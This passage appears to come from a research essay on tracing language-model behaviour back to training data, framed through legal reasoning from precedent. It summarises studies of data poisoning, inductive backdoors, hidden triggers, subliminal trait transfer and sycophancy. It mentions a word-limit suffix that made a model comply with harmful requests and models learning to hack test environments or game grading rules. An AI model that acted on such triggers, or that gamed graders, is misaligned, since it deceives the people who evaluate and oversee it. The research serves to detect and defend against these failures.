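Vector Filter uses only *v* · *a*(*x*, *y*), so it can give a high score to an example from which the model would learn nothing new. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to invert the Hessian.

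The methods were tested on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. When the models were retrained on filtered data, Concept Influence changed their "evil" scores more reliably than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced a score of about 1%, while training on a small selection from it produced a score roughly ten times as high. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which have little visible connection with malice.

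The results were different on OASST1, a collection of conversations that people wrote for training assistants. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but the evil score only to 0.8. Vector Filter, which takes the least compute of the methods, did best here, though all the evil scores were low on a scale that runs to 100.

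This work comes closest to an argument with factors when it uses sparse autoencoder features. Kowal and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge and grouped the influential training examples by feature. The top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and cookery with ordinary influence functions, but slavery, conspiracy theories, crime and criticism of society with Concept Influence. Removing groups of examples chosen by these features also changed the evil trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions.

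An auditor could use such labels to describe how a cited example resembles the focus case and how it differs. The auditor would get the direction in which each group pushes the model from the model's weights, whereas in the result model a person or a correlation in the data has to supply it. But an example about slavery may influence the model through something the label does not mention. The auditor also has to choose *v* in advance, which for the maze agent would mean already suspecting the corner.

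### A harmful habit from real preference data

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had made harmful on purpose. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a fault that nobody had planted, which appeared when the developers of OLMo 2 7B used direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO training case has a prompt and two answers, one accepted and one rejected, and training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A DPO case is closer to a lawsuit than an ordinary labelled example is, because it has two sides and a winner.

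Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request, but it complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Adding format instructions to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

To trace the habit, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 such requests, subtracted the activations for the old refusals from those for the new, harmful answers, and used the average difference as a probe. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made it comply too, but again only when the request included a formatting instruction. They then calculated the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe.

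A request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance was near the top, and its accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. A request for exaggerated insults about an annoying person, set in a fantasy world, was near the bottom, and its accepted answer refused. A lawyer would treat these as apparently conflicting precedents and look for a difference that reconciles them. The two cases differ in several ways, including the target of the insult and the fictional setting, but nothing in the training data establishes which difference matters.

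The researchers retrained the model on altered data and tested it on 120 requests from real chatbot conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing the pairs that a gradient method or a language-model judge selected. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing every pair that included an answer from any of the four most suspect models reduced harmful answers by 84%.

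These results are causal. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge, but both alternatives did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. The interventions also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Nobody yet knows why a word limit leads the model to comply with harmful requests. Many of the top-ranked prompts contain detailed instructions about tone and format, so the model may have learned to follow detailed instructions even when the request is harmful. But the pairs could also have taught it simply to comply with harmful requests. Removing them weakens either lesson, so it doesn't show which one the model learned.

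Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find unwanted behaviour without naming it first. They compared randomly chosen test prompts with randomly chosen training pairs and grouped them by similarity. Some groups contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. The researchers do not claim that the method would have found the formatting trigger by itself.

### Filters that make no difference

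Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove more ordinary habits. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and targeted seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling upset users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest. This generally worked no better than removing examples at random, except for refusals of harmful requests.

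The methods had worked on a simpler test, in which the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and removed half of the total.

| How they chose what to remove | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
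| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so which examples remain seems to matter as well as how many. The judge, which only read the documents, did best. Influence scores may therefore be most useful in a dataset like Paulo and colleagues', where every example is visibly bad and reading them does little to tell them apart.

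Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were present before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant-like character that almost any conversational training brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the seven. If so, an auditor who searches only the fine-tuning data will miss the earlier training cases that those behaviours came from.

### Looking for causes in pretraining

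In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. They then used sparse autoencoders to compare these models with versions trained on good advice. The harmful training had strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and weakened features for refusal and empathy.

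They then changed individual features while the models were answering. About a fifth of the 126 features they selected could make a well-behaved model misaligned, while randomly chosen features almost never did. One of the selected features made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening a harmful feature or strengthening a protective one reduced misalignment in some fine-tuned models to about 1%. These interventions are causal evidence that the features control the behaviour.

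The link from the features to training data is only correlational. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They searched a substitute collection because the models' developers have not published their pretraining data. Nobody knows whether the models were trained on these documents or, if they were, whether that training created the features.

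As a partial check, the researchers fine-tuned models on the documents. Fine-tuning on the human-written text, lightly cleaned up and paired with prompts, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When the researchers fine-tuned on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.4%, with few incoherent answers. The same model gave 4.0% misaligned answers when fine-tuned on questions and answers based on random documents.

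Both the content of the documents and the form in which it appears in training therefore matter. An auditor who cites a villain's speech from the web as a precedent for an assistant's threat has found a similar text, but does not yet have evidence that the model learned the threat from it.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

These training sets all existed before training began, but in reinforcement learning the agent collects its training records as it learns. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Snapshot of Influence* that each record therefore affects the agent in two ways, by changing the weights and by changing what the agent experiences later. Standard attribution methods assume a fixed dataset and ignore the second effect.

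This matters especially for goals. If an agent begins to favour corners early in training, it will collect many records of running to corners and few of reaching cheese elsewhere, even if some mazes place it there. The case base then lacks cases that separate the goal of reaching corners from the goal of reaching cheese, partly because the agent has already started to learn the wrong one.

Even the recorded outcome of a case may be wrong, which would make the case unreliable as a precedent. Hu and colleagues studied PPO, a common algorithm that labels each action with an advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. The records that most harmed learning often had badly wrong advantages, with good actions marked as bad or the reverse.

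Hu and colleagues avoid the circularity by tracing influence within a single round of training. In a driving game, they followed the records that taught a car to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, almost any record that rewarded slowing down was influential, whatever the traffic. Later, the influential records came from similar traffic situations, as a lawyer would expect of good precedents. Near the end of training, the influence scores were mostly noise. So the training cases an auditor sees depend on which stage of training they examine.

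*RL-IF* traces the influence of training records across several rounds. In a moon-landing game, some records looked harmful within their own round but helped the agent in the long run. For two simulated robots, its linear datamodeling scores were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, so even the better method predicted the results of retraining poorly. Including each record's effect on later experience hardly changed the scores, but that test covered only two rounds, which gave an altered agent little time to reach new situations.

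Researchers mostly use these methods to make training more efficient. RL-IF's filter reduced toxic output from the language model GPT-Neo more than three times as fast as standard training, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters out faulty reasoning in a similar way. Such filters keep the records that raise the expected reward. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, records that train an agent to seek the corner also raise the reward, so the filter would keep them. An auditor would have to trace a particular action, such as running to a corner with no cheese, and Hu and colleagues' method can do this too.

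### A planted trigger

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution where the cause was known. He used reinforcement learning to teach a small language model to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". He first introduced the link with a short round of supervised training. In the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, he made half of the rollouts (the model's attempts at answering) eligible for a bonus, which they earned if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should pick out the rollouts that earned the bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing such rollouts and retraining weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random ones had no effect.

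Nautiyal repeated the experiment with three random seeds and released the tests as BehaviorTrace.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts that triggered QZXBT after training | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Correct picks, best targeted method | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Correct picks, gradient size alone | 42% | 40% | 39% |
| Correct picks expected by chance | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Ranking single rollouts by gradient direction (chance = 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
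| Ranking single rollouts by gradient size (chance = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Match between the trigger word's gradient and the target (cosine) | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The targeted methods made more than four times as many correct picks as chance, but ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, did as well or better on two of the three seeds. The training algorithm, GRPO, explains this result. It has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average, so a group whose answers all earn the same reward has no effect on the weights. The planted bonus made rewards differ, so large gradients marked the steps in which it was active. Among those early steps, no method did appreciably better than chance.

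Nautiyal next scored individual rollouts, using new answers from a saved version of each model because the training logs did not contain the original text. After training, the model assigned higher probability to answers with QZXBT, and a simple measure of probability identified them at least as well as the gradient methods did, so he adjusted for fluency. After this adjustment, the gradient's direction separated the rollouts on two seeds, and its size separated them on a different pair of seeds. On seed 1, generating new answers was enough to lower the direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance.

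On all three seeds, the gradient of the word QZXBT itself matched a target built from the places where the word occurred in real answers, but not a target that placed the word artificially at the start of a reply. In a whole rollout, the rest of the answer obscured this signal. An auditor might therefore do better to trace a few words than an entire case.

The experiment used one small model and one made-up word, which is an easier target than a learned goal because a text search can find it. If attribution is this unstable with an easy target, an auditor should not base an argument on the ten top-ranked rollouts from a single run.

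### What a successful filter proves

If removing certain training examples changes a behaviour more than removing the same number at random, those examples helped to cause it. This is better evidence of causation than a high influence score or a similarity between the example and the output, and an argument from precedent can offer only a justification. But Paulo and colleagues removed about 1,180 examples at a time, and Xiao and Aranguri up to 30,000, so their results do not establish that any single case an auditor might cite made a difference.

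The change in behaviour after retraining without a group of examples also doesn't show what the model learned from them. For example, two maze agents could be trained on the same runs, with one learning to seek cheese and the other to seek corners. Deleting those runs and retraining would weaken both habits, and the filter would look equally successful for both agents.

Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of the examples and retraining. Betley's team added a harmless reason for the insecure code. Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from their training documents, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before, so it had not learned to do so from bold text in those documents. Both teams were in effect testing whether a distinction that a lawyer might draw mattered to training.

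Xiao and Aranguri could do the same for OLMo 2 by deleting the formatting instructions from the highest-ranked prompts, keeping the accepted and rejected answers, and retraining the model. If a word limit no longer led the model to give harmful answers, the instructions in those prompts would be part of the cause; otherwise, the auditor would have to reject that explanation.

Even then, a behaviour can become rarer because the model has learned less overall. One of Rosser and Lee's filters seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but the retrained model had barely become an assistant and behaved like the original on every other measure too. A maze agent that reaches bare corners less often after filtering may have stopped seeking them, or may just have become worse at finding its way.

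## When no single training case shows what was learned

An argument from precedent can only use features that someone can see in the cited case. In the maze, an auditor whose list of factors omits the corner can still notice the corner and add it. But language models have learned preferences, personas and bad habits from training data in which a careful reader finds nothing to add to the list from any single case.

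### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their main experiment, they use a system prompt to instruct a language model (the teacher) to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the same model (the student) on the rest, without the system prompt. The student then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

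*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with other animals. In one version, mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% of answers to 50.4%. The same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when tested without the system prompt it had seen in training, so an auditor can miss the trait by testing a model in a setting that differs from its training.

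Suppose an auditor asks why the student answered "wolf". The available precedents are requests to continue a list such as 145, 267, 389, with replies such as 412, 533, 654. These cases share no relevant factor with a question about animals. The lists also look the same whichever animal the teacher loved, so they support "owl" just as well.

Cloud's team proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any teacher output, on any subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

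Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, derive an approximation that makes this easier to see. They create the trait by adding a small vector Δ to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a vector of its own. The student's first step in imitating the teacher's numbers points approximately along

*F*Δ,

where the matrix *F* measures how strongly each possible change affects the predicted numbers. The step's component along Δ has the sign of Δᵀ*F*Δ, which is never negative because *F* has no negative eigenvalues. Imitating the numbers therefore pulls the student towards the trait, or at worst leaves it where it was.

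Each list carries very little of this signal. A few hundred lists were enough to recover Δ almost exactly when the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every next number, but tens of thousands were still far from enough when it trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled.

### Does the student have to be a copy of the teacher?

Cloud's team found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required, because only similar networks connect the same odd patterns of numbers with the same preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained many pairs of small Pythia models and counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student.

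| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is usually far weaker without them.

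Tang and her co-authors also replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of other models had found that similar changes removed most of the effect. Where frequencies carry the trait, no single case can show it, because a frequency is a property of the whole set of lists.

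Students can also acquire traits more harmful than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that they acquired a tendency to hack in a simulated working environment, although the effect depended heavily on the exact set-up.

### Scoring the lists, and reading them together

Influence scores do not depend on what a case appears to be about, so they might identify influential cases that a reader would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models and three animals for each. With one Qwen model and a preference for dogs, the 30% of lists that EK-FAC ranked highest had as much effect as the whole dataset. EK-FAC separated the lists less well for elephants. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, its ranking of whole lists made no detectable difference.

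Scoring individual tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text, worked better. The most reliable method overall picked out the tokens at which teachers with other favourite animals would have continued differently, but an auditor rarely has those other teachers. EK-FAC also needs a target answer such as "dog", so the auditor must already suspect the trait. Even a perfect ranking would give the auditor only numbers to read.

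Groups of cases are more informative than single cases. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that training on the lists shifts the student's activations mainly along one direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. If many cases push in the same direction, an auditor can look for what they have in common.

Egan and colleagues do this without knowing the trait. They take several datasets from one suspect teacher, covering tasks such as number lists, code and news summaries, and fine-tune the same original model on each. Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights and *S* the covariance matrix of the changes. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

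*S*⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1.

The average keeps what the datasets share, and *S*⁻¹ reduces the directions in which they differ. The tasks require different skills, but the teacher's preference affects all of them in a similar way. When the researchers pushed a model far along the estimated direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing a suitable amount of the direction eliminated the preference without harming performance on the tasks. The experiments covered only animal preferences in one model. The formula also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find.

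*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt under which the original model would be most likely to produce all the training replies. From 10,000 number lists per animal, SALVE recovered prompts that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 7 for the best earlier method. SALVE resembles Dworkin's judge, who looks for the principle that best fits the past decisions taken together. SALVE's task is easier, though, because in this experiment a real instruction lay behind every reply.

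### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

The training cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, are easy to read. In one experiment, a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one of 208 outdated American bird names from an 1838 book. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 behaved on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

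In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that all fit Adolf Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner, and the model took on his persona. The team also created inductive backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, and in an inductive backdoor, that trigger never appeared with the behaviour in training. One model was trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals from the first film.

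An auditor who is shown only the answer about Wagner as a precedent has no reason to think of Hitler, because millions of people like Wagner. The evidence comes from combining the details. If each were true of one person in ten, independently of the others, six together would fit only one person in a million. Influence scores for single details would probably help little, since removing any one of the 90 would leave 89 that still point to Hitler. A reader who saw twenty of them on one page might recognize him.

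For the bird names, a contrasting pair works better than a long list, because an auditor who sees an obsolete name beside the modern name of the same species can easily tell that the difference is age. Models seem to benefit from the same comparison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) mixed old bird names with several kinds of ordinary data, and the nineteenth-century persona was strongest when that data consisted of modern names for the same species.

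### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced it through the ordinary training of OLMo 3 7B. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

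The preference data contain no visible lesson of this kind. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 cases involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the user asks for a legitimate update. Accepted answers agree with users slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). An auditor given a list of precedents would see thousands of good answers preferred over worse ones.

The sycophancy came from a difference between the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the cases, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, and that apparently included traces of this sycophancy. Training on these cases alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the accepted and rejected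 answers.

Attribution did not find a smaller set of cases responsible for the sycophancy. The researchers used Xiao and Aranguri's probe method, which had greatly weakened the harmful habit in OLMo 2, but removing the 60,000 highest-ranked cases did not reduce sycophancy. A random 75,000 cases produced the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the data at random without reducing it. The researchers did not test influence functions, but any method that ranks single cases would face the same problem if nearly every case contributes a little.

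Grouping the cases by author would have helped. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of authors, the logarithm of the ratio between the two authors' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. An auditor could therefore treat the author as a factor and test the authors directly. The text of the answers doesn't identify the author, so developers would have to record it.

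### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

The effects of training cases also do not simply add up. Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it reply to requests for numbers from a user called Michael. The replies contained no German, and a student trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users or for nobody in particular. A new student trained on the combined data answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

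Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this result. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists led to German answers at most 4% of the time. Similar effects appeared in three other experiments.

| Poisoned cases | Trigger | Behaviour measured with the trigger | Poisoned cases only | With clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
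| Obsolete bird names | The name Michael | Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that game a grading rule | An instruction to satisfy the grader | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 labelled "7" | A white patch in the corner | Other digits classified as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the poisoned data, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student mostly associates the trait with the task, the more prominent feature. Clean cases contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the feature that predicts the trait. These cases work much like Bench-Capon's near misses, except that here the student learns an unwanted condition.

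A simple regression model reproduces the pattern. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*_c clean cases, the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c)).

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant *a* represents resistance to connecting the trait with the task, and *c* represents resistance to connecting it with the trigger. With *q* = 1 and the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned cases alone gives *L* ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean cases raises *L* to 0.76.

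The same formula shows how influence scores could mislead an auditor. At the full mixture, adding a few poisoned cases raises *L* about 400 times as much per case as adding a few clean ones. The scores would correctly identify the poisoned cases but make the clean data look irrelevant. The sum of the clean cases' individual effects predicts that deleting them all would lower *L* by less than 0.01, but it would actually fall by 0.73.

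The result model of precedent does no better. If the task and the name are factors in favour of the trait, the poisoned precedent {task, name} does not force an outcome for an ordinary question from Michael, which has only the name. Adding the clean precedent {task}, decided the other way, still forces no outcome, yet the student's behaviour changes completely.

Citing the two precedents as a pair is more useful because they differ only in the trigger. For the digits, the pair shows everything that was learned, since a 3 with a patch is labeled "7" and a 3 without one is labeled "3". For the number lists, the pair shows the name but not the German, since both replies are just numbers.

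These experiments used small models and deliberately constructed data, but they still give developers a reason not to approve each batch of data separately. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

### Wrong lessons that a reader can see

Many misgeneralizations come from visible features. In the clearest kind, a feature accompanied the right answer throughout training, such as the corner in the mazes or the grey of the large cubes. A case that separates the feature from the right answer can expose the misgeneralization.

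Other training answers are openly bad. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, the WildGuard classifier separated them almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Reading such advice shows an auditor where to start, though it cannot establish how far a model will generalize from it. The same is true of a conspicuous trigger, such as the made-up word that Nautiyal planted.

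Even for sycophancy, some sources are visible in the data. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that the preferred ones offered significantly more emotional validation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a similar tendency, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Both studies concern comfort and validation, whereas OLMo 3 learned to abandon correct facts. An auditor may therefore find one kind of sycophancy in the data and miss the other.

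An auditor could test whether a behaviour has a visible source by having an unrelated model reword the training cases without changing their content, then retraining on the new versions. If the behaviour survives, a feature of the content probably causes it, and the auditor can cite that feature in an argument from precedent. If the behaviour disappears but the model still learns the task, the cause is more likely how the original author wrote, and the auditor should examine that author instead of reading more cases.

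## Factors and distinctions supplied by language models

Legal experts wrote CATO's 26 factors by hand, and people had to read each case to decide which factors it contained. Nobody will do that for the hundreds of thousands of texts used to fine-tune a language model. An auditor could use a second language model to do this work, but it would have to recognize factors in ordinary prose and then argue about them without inventing any.

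### Factors inside a model

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for CATO's factors in the activations of three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B). A language model wrote thousands of short passages about trade secret disputes, and two other models checked which factors each passage expressed. A passage for "no security measures", for example, describes a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Human checkers who could not see the labels agreed with the labels on 217 of 220 passages.

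For each factor, the researchers trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a passage contained that factor. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probes scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. The researchers then limited each probe to a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, and the best single features scored between 0.86 and 1.00. With five features, the probes scored at least 0.96 for every factor.

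These scores do not show that the models represent the legal concepts, because a classifier that only counted words and word pairs was also nearly perfect. A probe may respond to phrases like "shared drive" rather than to the idea of protecting a secret. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing the probes on passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording, for instance by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures.

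A feature with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms when a factor is rare. In the test set, passages without a given factor outnumbered those with it by almost 30 to one. A single feature with a typical AUC of 0.96 could find 90% of the passages with the factor and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, or about three wrong flags for every correct one.

Probes could still help explain why a maze agent ignores the cheese, which an argument from precedent leaves open. The agent may have failed to detect the cheese or may have learned not to pursue it. If a probe can read the cheese's position from the agent's network, the first explanation becomes less likely. But a network can carry information that its decisions never use. To find out whether the agent uses the cheese's position, the auditor would have to strengthen or weaken that feature and watch the output, as Vetter and colleagues did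 with features for manipulation and sarcasm. Zhang and Ashley leave that step to future work.

### Extracting factors from written cases

*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* tests a system in which each past case is a prose description of a credit card application and has its own language-model agent. The new case is a list of factors, such as a low debt-to-income ratio or a history of missed payments. Each agent decides whether this list covers everything in its own case. If it does, the case is relevant, and the agent picks out the listed factors that the case contains. AA-CBR then decides the new application, treating specific cases as exceptions to more general ones.

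The researchers tested the system on 50 sets of ten past cases and counted how often it reached the outcome that AA-CBR would reach with the correct factors. For comparison, they gave the same language model all the cases in a single prompt and asked for the outcome. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, averaged over the two possible default outcomes.

| Factors in the new case | Past cases that are relevant | Agents with AA-CBR | Single prompt |
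|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 35% | 57% |
| 7 | 13% | 45% | 66% |
| 8 | 25% | 70% | 54% |
| 9 | 50% | 84% | 48% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 49% |

The researchers conclude that formal reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows, but the design of the test suggests another explanation for much of the improvement. Only ten factors exist, so a new case with all ten covers every past case, and an agent that always answers "relevant" is always right about such a case. The agents tended to give that answer, which is wrong most often when few past cases are relevant. With six factors, about half of the tests contain no relevant case, so a program that always gave the default outcome would have beaten the agents' 35%.

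In an audit, this kind of mistake would erase distinctions. Suppose the new place is a bare corner and the past case is {cheese, corner}: go. Under AA-CBR, that case is irrelevant because the new place has no cheese. An agent that wrongly calls it relevant then looks only for factors on the new place's list, finds the corner and reports {corner}: go. The program then sends the mouse to the bare corner, and the opponent can't object that the past case had cheese because the agent's report omits it.

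Extraction was also unstable for relevant cases. Accuracy was about 80%, even though the researchers used the same prompt they had originally used to check the descriptions. Even accurate extraction may not be enough. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which compares language models with formal solvers on questions about contracts, finds that many legally sound inferences do not follow formally without assumptions that the text leaves unstated.

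### Deciding which differences matter

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, skipped extraction and gave language models trade secret cases as lists of factors, four to a case. The models had to do three tasks, with 253 problems for each:

- list every distinction between the new case and a precedent;
- decide, using CATO's hierarchy, whether a lawyer could emphasize or downplay one particular distinction;
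- list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasize and the other cannot downplay.

In their worked example, the plaintiff in the precedent took no security measures and lost. The new plaintiff also took none and had waived confidentiality, but the defendant in her case knew that the information was confidential. The defendant's knowledge is the only distinction, because the waiver weakens the new plaintiff's position and so gives her no reason to reject the precedent. This distinction is significant because it supports the claim that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, which nothing in the precedent supported.

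| Model | All distinctions | One distinction's role | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 100% | 30.0% | 0% |

In the last task, one wrong item makes the whole answer wrong, but this strict scoring explains only part of the drop. One problem that the researchers analyse has four distinctions. A model that independently judged each of four correctly 92% of the time would get all four right 72% of the time, but GPT-5 scored 23% overall. On the problem with four distinctions, gpt-oss-120b overlooked one link in the hierarchy, which was that the "invasive techniques" in the precedent supported the same legal issue as the "identical products" in the new case.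 It therefore called a difference significant when the other side could have downplayed it.

Better models have since replaced all of these and may make fewer such mistakes, but an auditor has little reason to rely on them for this work. Zhang and colleagues produced their answer key with an ordinary program that applies the rules exactly, and an auditor who has the factors and the hierarchy can do the same. A language model would be more useful for drawing up the hierarchy, for example by proposing that bribery can substitute for deception. The experiment didn't test whether models can do this, because Zhang and colleagues gave them a finished hierarchy.

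### Arguments with no basis

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write out HYPO's three-step arguments in full. The researchers again supplied the cases as lists of factors. GPT-4.1 then read each argument and recorded the factors attributed to each case. In 30 further problems, the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and the researchers instructed the models to say so and stop.

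| Model | Invented factors, per 100 real ones | Real factors mentioned | Stopped when no factor was shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0 | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.1 | 42% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.6 | 69% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.6 | 78% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 65% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.3 | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 8.6 | 73% | 23% |

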